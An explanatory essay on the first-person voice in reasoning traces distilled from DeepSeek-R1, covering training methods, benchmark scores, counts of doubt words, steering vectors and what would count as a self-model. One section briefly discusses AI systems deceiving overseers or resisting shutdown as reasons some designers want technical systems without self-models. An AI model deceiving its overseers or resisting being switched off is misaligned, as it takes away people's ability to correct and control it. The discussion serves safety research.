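# First-person deliberation in distilled reasoning traces

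## How reasoning traces are made and passed to smaller models

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes working notes before it answers. These notes, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, are ordinary text and can run to many pages on a hard problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with visible traces in January 2025. Developers have since trained many smaller models to reproduce such traces word for word. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to predict traces written by a teacher model.

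The traces are written in a first-person deliberative voice, which combines "I", self-addressed remarks, words of doubt, and explicit self-corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a training sample about a small programming task. The trace opens "Okay, I need to create a Python class called Dictionary", continues with "Hmm, let's think about the setup", and later includes "Wait, any edge cases?" The answer after the trace begins "To solve this problem, we need to", and contains no hesitation and no "I". A student model that has learned to write "I'm not sure" thousands of times might have acquired some representation of itself, or only a phrase. It is also unclear whether the student needs this voice, or whether notes in the style of a textbook proof would teach it equally well.

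### Chain of thought and checkable answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and computes each token from all the tokens before it. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work the problem needs while computing just a few tokens. Writing out steps eases that limit, because later tokens can depend on intermediate results already written. Early on, users got models to write such steps by putting worked examples before the question or adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

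DeepSeek got them by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes attempts, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it questions with answers that a program can check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The program compared the final answer of a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to attempts that put the reasoning between the required markers. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then computed an advantage for each attempt *i* from its reward and those of the other attempts at the same question:

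$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes right attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable. Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, a "wait" that helped reach the answer gets the same credit as one that merely appeared in a successful attempt.

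Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an olympiad-style exam for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational traces, which are the source of much of R1's use of "I", and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting checkpoint to generate most of a much larger training set. Finally, it fine-tuned the original base model on this set and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

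### The training set and the six students

DeepSeek also trained the students on the larger set, which holds 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Roughly half of the samples are mathematics and a quarter are code. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples, DeepSeek generated several responses to each question and kept only correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

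The remaining 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and what DeepSeek labels "self-cognition", presumably questions about the assistant itself. This matters for claims about self-models because an R1 student that describes itself may have learned the description from the self-cognition samples rather than from the voice of its mathematics traces.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six models on the set, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made two or three passes through the data for each model, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, so any improvement over their starting models came from predicting the teacher's text. The two smallest Qwen students started as models specialised in mathematics, and the largest Llama student started as an instruction-tuned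 assistant, which would already have written "I" in its replies.

### The tests and how they are scored

Most experiments on reasoning traces use the same few tests. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points. AMC23 draws on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, an easier round that qualifies top scorers for the AIME. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems that OpenAI selected. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and most researchers report only its hardest 198, GPQA Diamond. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

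The scores come from repeated sampling, because the same model can solve a problem once and miss it the next time. Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts: with *k* attempts at a problem and $p_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

DeepSeek used 64 attempts per problem for AIME and GPQA and 16 for MATH500. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, estimated it from *n* = 40 attempts, of which *c* were right:

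$$\text{pass@8} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{8}\Big/\binom{n}{8}$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 40 attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@8 of about 61% on that problem. Training that makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve mainly raises pass@1, while training that lets it solve new problems also raises pass@8.

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a model's score depends partly on which problems appear, with a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Averaging over many attempts at the same problems does not reduce this error. A gap of three percentage points between two student models on one year's AIME is one problem, which by itself is weak evidence that one model is better.

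These are DeepSeek's pass@1 scores for the students, with R1 and one ordinary chat model for comparison:

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
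| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scores not far above chance on the science questions. DeepSeek also trained the 32B model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. This gap explains why developers so often start training small reasoning models on another model's traces.

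### The fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a student's weights θ so as to lower a loss. For a question *x* and a target text of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, here the teacher's trace followed by its answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the negative log of the probability the student gave to one token, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is low. The terms add up to the negative log-probability of the student writing the teacher's exact text. The sum normally leaves out the question's tokens.

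Every token of the trace has the same weight in the training loss, so the student is trained to predict "I" and "wait" just as it is trained to predict the algebra. If the student gives the next "wait" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while a digit given a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05. The gradient on the student's raw score for the correct token has a magnitude of 1 minus the token's probability, which is 0.98 for the "wait" and 0.05 for the digit. If the student's earlier training included little writing in this first-person voice, much of the early fine-tuning will therefore go toward learning the voice, because that is where the student's predictions are worst.

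Hu and colleagues had R1 write one response to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the responses for five passes. Before training, the model solved problems in plain numbered steps and rarely wrote words such as "wait" or "maybe". Afterwards, its word frequencies closely resembled R1's. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.8% to 61.2%, a large part of the way to the 72.6% reached by the model DeepSeek distilled from the same starting model with some 800,000 samples, though the sampling settings differed. Because the model's style and accuracy changed together, the experiment cannot show how much either change contributed to the other.

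Hu and colleagues also left R1's mistakes in the training data. R1 answered 85.4% of the problems correctly, so around 130 of the 920 traces ended in a wrong answer. The student learned to predict those traces as faithfully as the rest, because the loss measures how closely its text matches the teacher's, not whether the text is correct.

The student also learns expressions of doubt from the teacher's text. During fine-tuning, it predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, not its own. An "I'm not sure" in the target text follows a step written by the teacher, a model of 671 billion parameters. A student of 1.5 billion parameters learns to put the phrase there whether or not the step is hard for a model of its size. At test time, the student continues its own text, which contains its own mistakes, and the training loss does not guarantee that it will express doubt where those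 mistakes occur.

Developers can choose other losses. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained a copy of a reasoning model to match the original's answer after seeing only the first part of the trace, and computed the loss on the answer tokens alone. The student therefore reads "wait" but no longer has to reproduce it. However, this student could already reason. A student that can't yet reason has to learn from the trace itself, and word-for-word prediction is still the standard way to do that.

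### Teachers in 2026

R1 is now one of many models used as teachers. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, collected traces for 5,000 mathematics problems from eleven open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters: R1 itself, five Qwen reasoning models including QwQ-32B, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, Mistral's Magistral-Small and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. They fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces and found that the strongest teacher often did not produce the best student. They also measured the students' average surprise per token before fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B on R1's traces it was 0.83 (again in natural logarithms), which means that the model gave R1's next token a typical probability of about 0.44.

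R1's licence helped to make this trade possible. The model card, in the copy that Modular hosts, permits commercial use and expressly includes distillation.

Several leading laboratories withhold their models' full reasoning traces. OpenAI hid the reasoning steps of its o1 and o3 models, as the newsletter *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted when R1 appeared. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its thinking in full, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the rest, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's documentation page *extended thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as the purpose. Claude Mythos Preview omits even the summary unless the developer requests it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

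A summary of a reasoning trace can still end up in a training set, but the student model then copies the summary's prose instead of the original deliberation. The first-person voice remains, as in a sample summary in Anthropic's documentation that begins "Let me break this down."

### Why the voice matters to some designers

For a company that sells an assistant, a friendly "I" in the reasoning traces does little harm. It is more of a concern for designers who want a system limited to a technical domain, such as mathematics or engineering, that is very good at its subject and knows as little as possible about people or itself.

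The argument is roughly that deceiving an overseer requires some model of what the overseer believes, and resisting being switched off requires some representation of oneself as a thing that people can switch off, whereas proving a theorem requires neither. If a system could become highly capable in a domain without people, and without acquiring either kind of model, it would lack parts that the most worrying behaviours require.

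In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs that work without human models, though they granted that avoiding such models looks difficult. Their term "human models" covers systems that learn human values from what people say or do, as well as attempts to imitate "other aspects of human cognition or behaviour". A student model that copies humanlike deliberation seems to fall under the second category.

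Yoshua Bengio and colleagues aim for a related property in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and that people could use for, among other things, research on safer and more capable successors. To keep agency from emerging, they fix a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, or restrict the system to counterfactual queries. These safeguards depend on what the system optimises and what people may ask it, so changing the pronouns in its training text would not provide them, and writing "I" in its notes would not make a Scientist AI an agent.

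Removing a system's self-model entirely would go a step further, and it has a drawback. Users of a mathematics or engineering tool want it to report how likely it is to be wrong, which requires some representation of its own reliability. A sensible version of the proposal would have to allow this and exclude the rest, such as a persistent identity or a picture of the system's own situation among people. It is also unclear whether first-person text builds any such representation. If it does not, removing the text offers no protection.

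Designers cannot assume that data on a technical subject will be impersonal. A mathematics corpus written by a chat or reasoning model has a first-person speaker throughout. For R1's general-purpose samples, DeepSeek also asked for thinking that starts from who the users are and what they need, including needs they have not stated. Those samples are easy to leave out, but the base model's pretraining text is harder to clean. DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately synthetic text, and still observed that some of the pages contained large numbers of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

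## What the first-person voice consists of and where it comes from

Removing the first-person voice from a training set could mean deleting the word "I", phrases like "I'm not sure", or the failed attempts. Each edit removes something different from what the student model learns from, so an experiment on "the voice" is hard to interpret without separate names for its parts. The invented trace below contains all of these parts.

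The task is to find the remainder when $2^{100}$ is divided by 7. Successive powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 1 in a repeating cycle. Any exponent that is a multiple of 3 therefore gives 1, and so does any multiple of 6. The solver only needs the remainder when 100 is divided by 3 or 6.

| Line | Invented trace | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okay, so I need the remainder of $2^{100}$ divided by 7. | cue, person |
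| 2 | I'm a bit rusty on remainders, but let me think. | claim about the reasoner, cue, person |
| 3 | $2^6 = 64 = 9\cdot 7 + 1$, so $2^6$ leaves 1. | none |
| 4 | $100 = 6\cdot 16 + 2$, so the answer is $2^2 = 4$. | none (contains the slip) |
| 5 | Hmm, I'm not sure that's right. | doubt, cue, person |
| 6 | Let me check with the cycle of 3: $2^3 = 8$ leaves 1, and $100 = 3\cdot 33 + 1$, so the answer is $2^1 = 2$. | control move, cue, person |
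| 7 | That contradicts the 4, so I'll go back to the first division. | control move, person |
| 8 | $6\cdot 16 = 96$, so $100 = 6\cdot 16 + 4$, and $2^4 = 16$ leaves 2. | none |
| 9 | Both routes give 2. | none |

Lines 3, 8 and 9 would fit in a textbook unchanged, and so would line 4 but for the slip. The other lines draw on five components:

- Grammatical person is the choice of "I", "we" or no pronoun for whoever is solving the problem.
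- Self-addressed cues are remarks that the solver directs at itself and that add nothing to the argument, such as "okay" and "let me think".
- Stated doubt expresses uncertainty about the reasoning so far.
- Control moves change what the solver works on next. Line 6 is a check and line 7 is backtracking. A restart would throw away the whole attempt.
- Claims about the reasoner describe the solver rather than the problem: its skill, its memory, or what kind of thing it is. "As an AI" belongs here too.

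Doubt and control moves are easy to confuse because one often follows the other. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate them by function in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. Stated doubt adds information to the text about how reliable the reasoning is, and a correction is an action the model may then take. A solver who wrote line 5 and continued "anyway, the answer is 4" would have stated a doubt but made no control move. The trace also contains both kinds of correction they distinguish. The check in line 6 is proactive, since nothing has visibly gone wrong yet, and the return in line 7 is a reaction to the clash between 4 and 2.

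### Each component without the others

"I multiply 6 by 16 and get 96" has a first-person pronoun but no other feature from the list. DeepSeek used text of this kind to get short traces for trivial sums. It gave its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, worked examples to imitate, which the paper *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces. One begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and reaches 9 without any expression of doubt or any check. The solution that follows begins "We are asked to calculate the sum".

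That "we" is standard in human mathematical prose. It is grammatically first person, but it usually refers to the author and the reader together, and it doesn't describe anyone's state of mind. "We see that $2^6$ leaves 1" could replace line 3 of the invented trace without telling the reader anything about the solver. A filter that deleted every first-person pronoun would therefore alter a lot of text that has no deliberative voice.

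Cues and expressions of doubt do not need a pronoun either. "Okay, now the exponent" has none, and "the 4 may be wrong" has the same content as line 5 without mentioning a solver.

Control moves can also occur without the first-person voice. The recovery in lines 6 to 8 could be written impersonally as "Check with the cycle of 3: remainder 2. Contradiction with 4. Recomputing, $100 = 6\cdot 16 + 4$, so the remainder is 2." This version still contains a failed attempt and a return to an earlier point.

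A model can also use the language of a control move without making the move. Kim and colleagues print part of a trace by Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba model without later training as an assistant, on a problem about the smallest sphere that can hold certain boxes. The model wrote that "we need another approach", restated the same algebraic identity, and repeated this cycle, which was still going at step 245. It used the "we" of a textbook and stated no doubt, but it never tried a new approach.

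A claim about the reasoner doesn't have to express doubt or correct anything. "As an AI, I have no calculator" doesn't cast doubt on any step, and "this system often slips in long division" doesn't even use "I". Stated doubt, as in line 5, concerns one result, while a claim about the reasoner, as in line 2, concerns a lasting trait. Of the five components, this one looks the most relevant to whether a student acquires a self-model. However, a student can easily copy such claims even when they aren't true of it. If it writes "I'm a bit rusty", it has reproduced a human excuse, since language models don't get out of practice.

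A single trace can use the first person in several of these ways. One of DeepSeek's training samples solves a competition problem about minimising a sum of square roots. Early on, it contains "It reminds me of the problem where you have to break up a path", which implies a memory that no reader can verify. It later contains "Earlier, I found that", followed by a formula that appears a few lines above. This second phrase refers to the text itself, and "the calculation above gives" could replace it without changing the meaning.

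### How researchers count it

Most of the available counts measure stated doubt. The largest comes from a second paper by the same group. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, collected 9,600 traces from eight open models, two for each of 600 competition problems. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 copy out every passage that expressed doubt, together with the word or short phrase that signalled it. GPT-5 returned over 99,000 passages, or about ten per trace. These are the shares of six common signals, as a percentage of all signals in each model family:

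| Signal | Qwen3 (four models) | QwQ-32B | R1 students (7B, 32B) | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maybe" | 37.9 | 34.3 | 23.5 | 19.9 |
| "wait" | 12.1 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 18.4 |
| "hmm" | 8.6 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| "perhaps" | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 31.4 |
| "I think" | 7.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| "let me check" | 12.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 (as "let's check") |

"Wait" ranks only third or fourth in each family, though the group lists "but wait" as a separate signal. The order was different in the group's other paper, where Kim and colleagues looked only at cases in which a reasoning model had corrected itself on suspicion alone. Of nearly 800 such cases from four models, "wait" appeared in 73.0% and "maybe" in 32.9%, with "actually" next at 12.4%. The two results are compatible if models use "maybe" for everyday doubt and "wait" tends to come before a change of course.

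From the 99,000 passages, the group settled on ten doubt markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The measure for a trace $y$ is simply the number of times the words in this set $\mathcal{T}$ occur:

$$E(y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \text{count}(t, y)$$

The 7B Qwen student of R1 averaged 182.5 markers in responses of 13,054 tokens, or about 14 per 1,000 tokens. The 100 problems used were hard for the model, which had solved each in only one to four of eight attempts, so its rate on ordinary problems may be lower. Training sets can be just as dense. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 77 uses of "wait" per response in LIMO-v2, a public collection of 800 traces by R1, its 32B Qwen student and QwQ-32B.

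The marker list leaves out "I think", "let me verify" and "make sure", all of which GPT-5 identified as signals of doubt. Its ten words still cover 75 to 93% of the occurrences of each family's 15 leading signals, but none of them is a pronoun. The invented trace has two markers, "hmm" and "check", and six first-person words. Changing every "I" to "we" would leave its marker count at two. Deleting line 5 and replacing "check" with "verify" would reduce the count to zero but leave five of the six first-person words. A student trained on traces with few markers has therefore seen less stated doubt, but the marker count doesn't measure how often it has seen "I".

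Even as a measure of doubt, the count is rough. When Kim and colleagues asked the later model GPT-5.4 to count uncertainty expressions directly, the average for their baseline was about 21 per response. The problems may differ from the 100 used for the figure of 182.5, but a gap that wide suggests either that many markers express no separate doubt or that GPT-5.4 merged or missed many that did. Some markers clearly serve other purposes. "Check" can open a confident verification, and "wait" can introduce a recalled fact, as in a sentence the group lists that gives 2023 as 7 times 17 squared and ends with "right?".

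Response length also distorts comparisons between models. On AIME 2024, R1's 1.5B student wrote "wait" 75% more often per response than the 14B student, and "perhaps" 235% more often. The smaller students write longer responses, so some of that difference would appear even if both models used the words at the same rate per token.

Students can also express doubt without using the words on a marker list. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine markers during generation, R1's students wrote "hold on", "it's possible that" or "on closer look" instead. Hu and colleagues blocked a similar set, including "but" and "me", in the student they had trained on R1's AIME solutions. In one solution, that student switched to Chinese mid-problem and wrote a sentence that translates roughly as "but wait, we may have missed some cases", which a marker count would not record as doubt.

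The same experiment roughly shows how much of the behaviour depends on the words. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o count instances of what they call metacognitive awareness, meaning reflection on one's own reasoning. On AIME 2024, the count fell from 7.64 to 4.56 per response when the words were unavailable. The category combines hesitation, verification and backtracking, so the drop could reflect fewer expressions of doubt, less checking and backtracking, or both.

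Hu and colleagues' word classes mix the components differently. Their "anthropomorphic" class contains "me" (person), "okay" and "hold on" (cues), and "perhaps" and "maybe" (doubt). They count "alternatively" as a logical connector, whereas Kim and colleagues treat it as a doubt marker. A high score in the anthropomorphic class shows that a model writes like R1, but not which of these components accounts for the score.

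Classifying whole sentences separates doubt from control moves better. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into six categories by function: restating the task, deducing, adding outside knowledge, testing an example, estimating uncertainty, and backtracking. They ran five models distilled from R1 and five ordinary models on 100 varied tasks and had GPT-4o label each sentence. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models 14.4. A larger share of the distilled models' sentences expressed uncertainty, backtracked or tested examples, and a smaller share added knowledge. Both groups restated the task and deduced in similar shares of their sentences. Responses were capped at 1,000 tokens, so for longer traces the labels probably cover only the opening.

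Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the categories inside three of the students. For each category they averaged the model's internal activations over the sentences with that label and subtracted the average over all the data:

$$\mathbf{u} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{category}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{all}}$$

The result is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to the model's activations while it writes. Adding the backtracking vector made the students abandon their current approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. Adding or subtracting the uncertainty vector likewise made statements of uncertainty more or less frequent. Most of the categories had distinct directions, which fits the view that doubt and backtracking are separate behaviours in a student, though these two may still overlap somewhat.

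The six categories do not cover grammatical person or claims about the reasoner. For example, "I backtrack to the division" and "back to the division" get the same label. None of these counting schemes measures how often a trace uses "I" rather than "we", or how often it describes its writer.

### How "I" entered R1's traces

The best evidence for where the pronoun comes from is DeepSeek's own account. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, tended to write "we" or to use no first-person pronoun, while R1 uses "I" more often. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the change as deliberate and "primarily product-driven," because users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person's first-person thoughts. The company adds that users may place unwarranted trust in such traces. It writes that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered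 heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence.

To build R1's first fine-tuning data, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write multiple traces for each of several thousand problems and kept the readable ones that ended in the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then used the rewritten pairs as examples to convert further traces to the same style, and people verified the results. DeepSeek wanted the thinking in this set to start by making sense of the problem, to include reflection and verification, and to use the first person throughout.

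DeepSeek also controlled the plain style of the answers. R1-Zero gave only the result after its reasoning, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write full solutions from the traces, with instructions to be concise and "avoid colloquial language". R1's traces are chattier than its textbook-style solutions partly because DeepSeek used different instructions for the two parts of the response.

DeepSeek gives no pronoun counts, so the size of the shift from "we" to "I" is unknown. R1-Zero sometimes used "I" too. The best-known excerpt from an intermediate version reads "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and later "Let's reevaluate this". The prompt template may have encouraged a humanlike manner from the start, since it described an assistant that thinks about the reasoning "in the mind" before answering the user.

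R1-Zero also offers a rough test of whether reasoning ability needs "I", because it mostly wrote "we" or no first-person pronoun and still matched R1 in mathematics and science. It came within two points of R1 on AIME 2024 and scored higher on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). R1 was much stronger in programming. The two models differ in far more than their pronouns, since R1 went through later rounds of training and was rewarded for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's own tests. R1-Zero also wrote "wait" often, so its scores don't show whether reasoning ability needs expressions of doubt.

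Straight after fine-tuning on the first-person traces, the intermediate checkpoint scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%. DeepSeek attributes the low starting score to the small size of the fine-tuning set. It is unclear whether the first-person wording helped, hurt or made no difference, because there is no version fine-tuned on the same traces in an impersonal style to compare it with.

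### Where the doubt words came from

The word "wait" has a different origin from "I". During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek observed a sudden rise in the use of "wait" in passages where the model reconsidered earlier steps. DeepSeek had not given the model reasoning traces to imitate, so reinforcement learning was enough, at least in that model, to make an expression of doubt common.

Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to produce the first-person voice in a smaller model. Hu and colleagues compared their distilled 32B student with DAPO-32B, which other researchers had trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems without a teacher's traces. On the AIME 2024 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" were frequent in the student's responses but almost never appeared in DAPO-32B's, where "alternatively" was also nearly absent. The two models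 used mathematical vocabulary such as "denote" and "simplify" about equally, with slightly more of it from DAPO-32B. The student's responses were longer, averaging 13,975 tokens against 7,916, but this difference is too small to explain why DAPO-32B almost never used the deliberative words.

DAPO-32B writes as if presenting a worked solution, with headings such as "Step 1" and sentences such as "we need to compute". It occasionally verifies an earlier step, and Hu and colleagues note that both the base model and its reinforcement-trained descendants can backtrack. DAPO-32B can therefore verify steps and backtrack while expressing very little doubt. It solved 50.6% of the AIME problems in this style, three times the base model's rate and about 11 percentage points below the distilled student's, though the two trained models differ in more than their use of doubt words.

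Hu and colleagues also counted the words in the base model's responses and found nearly the same profile as DAPO-32B's. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses words that its base model already uses, and does little for words that the base model rarely writes. R1-Zero doesn't fit this pattern as easily, probably because it started from a different base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base is about 20 times larger than Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek says its pretraining text included a significant volume of reasoning traces. If DeepSeek-V3-Base already sometimes wrote "wait" followed by a correction, reinforcement learning could have made this more frequent. No experiment has varied the pretraining text to test this.

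A student skips that process and learns its vocabulary from the traces. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on the 800 traces of LIMO-v2, which use "wait" often and "perhaps" relatively rarely. The resulting students expressed doubt mainly with "wait". R1's own students, by contrast, often use "perhaps", especially the small ones on hard problems. The fine-tuned Qwen3 students also picked up the pronoun "I". On the sphere problem, Qwen3-8B-Base had repeated "we need another approach" past step 240, but after fine-tuning it began with "Okay, so I need to find the smallest sphere".

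## What would count as a self-model

A student model that has learned to write "I" from R1's traces may have learned nothing else about itself. Whether it has a self-model depends on what the term means, and people use it for anything from a writing habit to a model's knowledge that it is a particular AI system. A student could have some of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Sense | What the system has | Test |
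|---|---|---|
| 1. Pronoun habit | It writes "I" for whoever is solving the problem. | Count the pronouns in its text on new problems. |
| 2. Derivation tracking | It keeps track of which results stand, which attempts failed and what remains to be done. | Change a line of the trace and see whether the later steps change to match. |
| 3. Error estimation | It has an estimate of its own chance of being wrong on this problem or step. | Compare its doubt with its own error rate on problems that other solvers find easier or harder. |
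| 4. Ability knowledge | It knows its lasting strengths, weaknesses and tendencies. | Ask about one of them, change it by further training, and ask again. |
| 5. Self-identification | It represents itself as a particular AI system, distinct from its users and from other systems. | Supply facts about that system under its name and see whether it acts on them as facts about itself. |

A model's use of "I" is easy to measure but proves little about whether it has a self-model. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked an instruction-tuned model to write an entry in its own diary. The model used "I" in a grammatically correct way, but it described a typical human day rather than its own life.

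The invented trace about $2^{100}$ can be used to test derivation tracking. Line 4 wrongly gives the answer as 4, line 6 gives 2, and line 7 begins "That contradicts the 4". An experimenter could change the 4 to a 2 and let a model continue after line 6. If the model tracks the derivation, it will find that the two answers agree. If it has only learned that a correction tends to follow a check, it may still report a contradiction. Tracking the derivation takes the same skill whether the model or someone else wrote the earlier lines.

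Error estimation is harder to test because solvers tend to find the same problems difficult. Suppose R1 solves problem A in 95% of attempts, B in 90% and C in 30%, while its student manages 90%, 20% and 10%. A student that expresses doubt on C but not on A may simply recognise problems that look hard. Problem B is the informative one, because doubt is appropriate for the student there but not for R1. With many such problems, an experimenter could fit

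$$d(x) = a + b\,e_S(x) + c\,e_T(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is how often the student expresses doubt on problem $x$, and $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the error rates of the student and the teacher. An estimate of the student's own errors would give a clearly positive $b$. Doubt copied from the teacher would give a positive $c$ and a $b$ near zero. Ordinary calibration tests leave out $e_T$, so a student can do fairly well on them with copied doubt.

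Testing for ability knowledge requires the retraining step because a student can memorise a description that happens to be true. For example, a student might write that it often makes mistakes in long division. After further training fixes those mistakes, the description should change if it depends on the student's actual ability, but stay the same if it was memorised.

### Monitoring and control

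Psychologists' terms for thinking about one's own thinking can also be applied to reasoning traces. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognitive processes into an object level and a meta-level. The object level carries out tasks such as recalling a name or solving an equation. According to the *Metacognition* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level. Monitoring passes information about current activity up to the meta-level, and control sends commands back down. Koriat (2007) describes people as observing themselves while they learn and solve problems, and regulating their thoughts and actions accordingly.

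In the invented trace, "I'm not sure that's right" looks like a product of monitoring, while the check and the return to the first division are control. But the framework doesn't specify what the object level is. The sentence could come from derivation tracking, if the object level is the derivation on the page, or from error estimation, if it is the model's own computation, which may be more or less reliable at a given step.

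The framework does not require a person at the meta-level. Nelson and Narens took the terms "object-level" and "meta-level" from the mathematician David Hilbert, who studied formal proofs by making statements about them. For example, "This proof contains an error" is a meta-level statement, but it does not mention a reasoner.

Monitoring can also rely on indirect cues, without direct access to the process it monitors. People often judge whether they are right by how easily an answer comes to them. According to the encyclopedia, this ease often accompanies correct recall but can also create an illusion of correctness. A student that estimated its risk of error from the number of digits in a multiplication would be using a cue in much the same way. That could count as error estimation, provided the cue predicts the student's own errors.

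### What "I" adds to a description

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he believed "I am making a mess".

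An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in the explanation of why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Pointing at the right man is not enough either. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could truly have said "he is making a mess", but he would have walked faster to catch the man he saw.

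In a reasoning trace, the obvious replacement for "I" is "the author of this derivation", and it often works. If a student's notes contain "the author of this derivation dropped a factor of 2 in line 4", the student can repair the line from that information alone. The error is visible in the text, and the repair is the same whether the error came from the student, R1 or a textbook.

The replacement fails when the relevant fact is about the system itself. Suppose a prompt contains a report that DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student gets a third of its long divisions wrong, and the model reading the prompt has a calculator. The report gives the model a special reason to use the calculator only if the model is that student. More facts about the student won't help if the model hasn't connected the description to itself.

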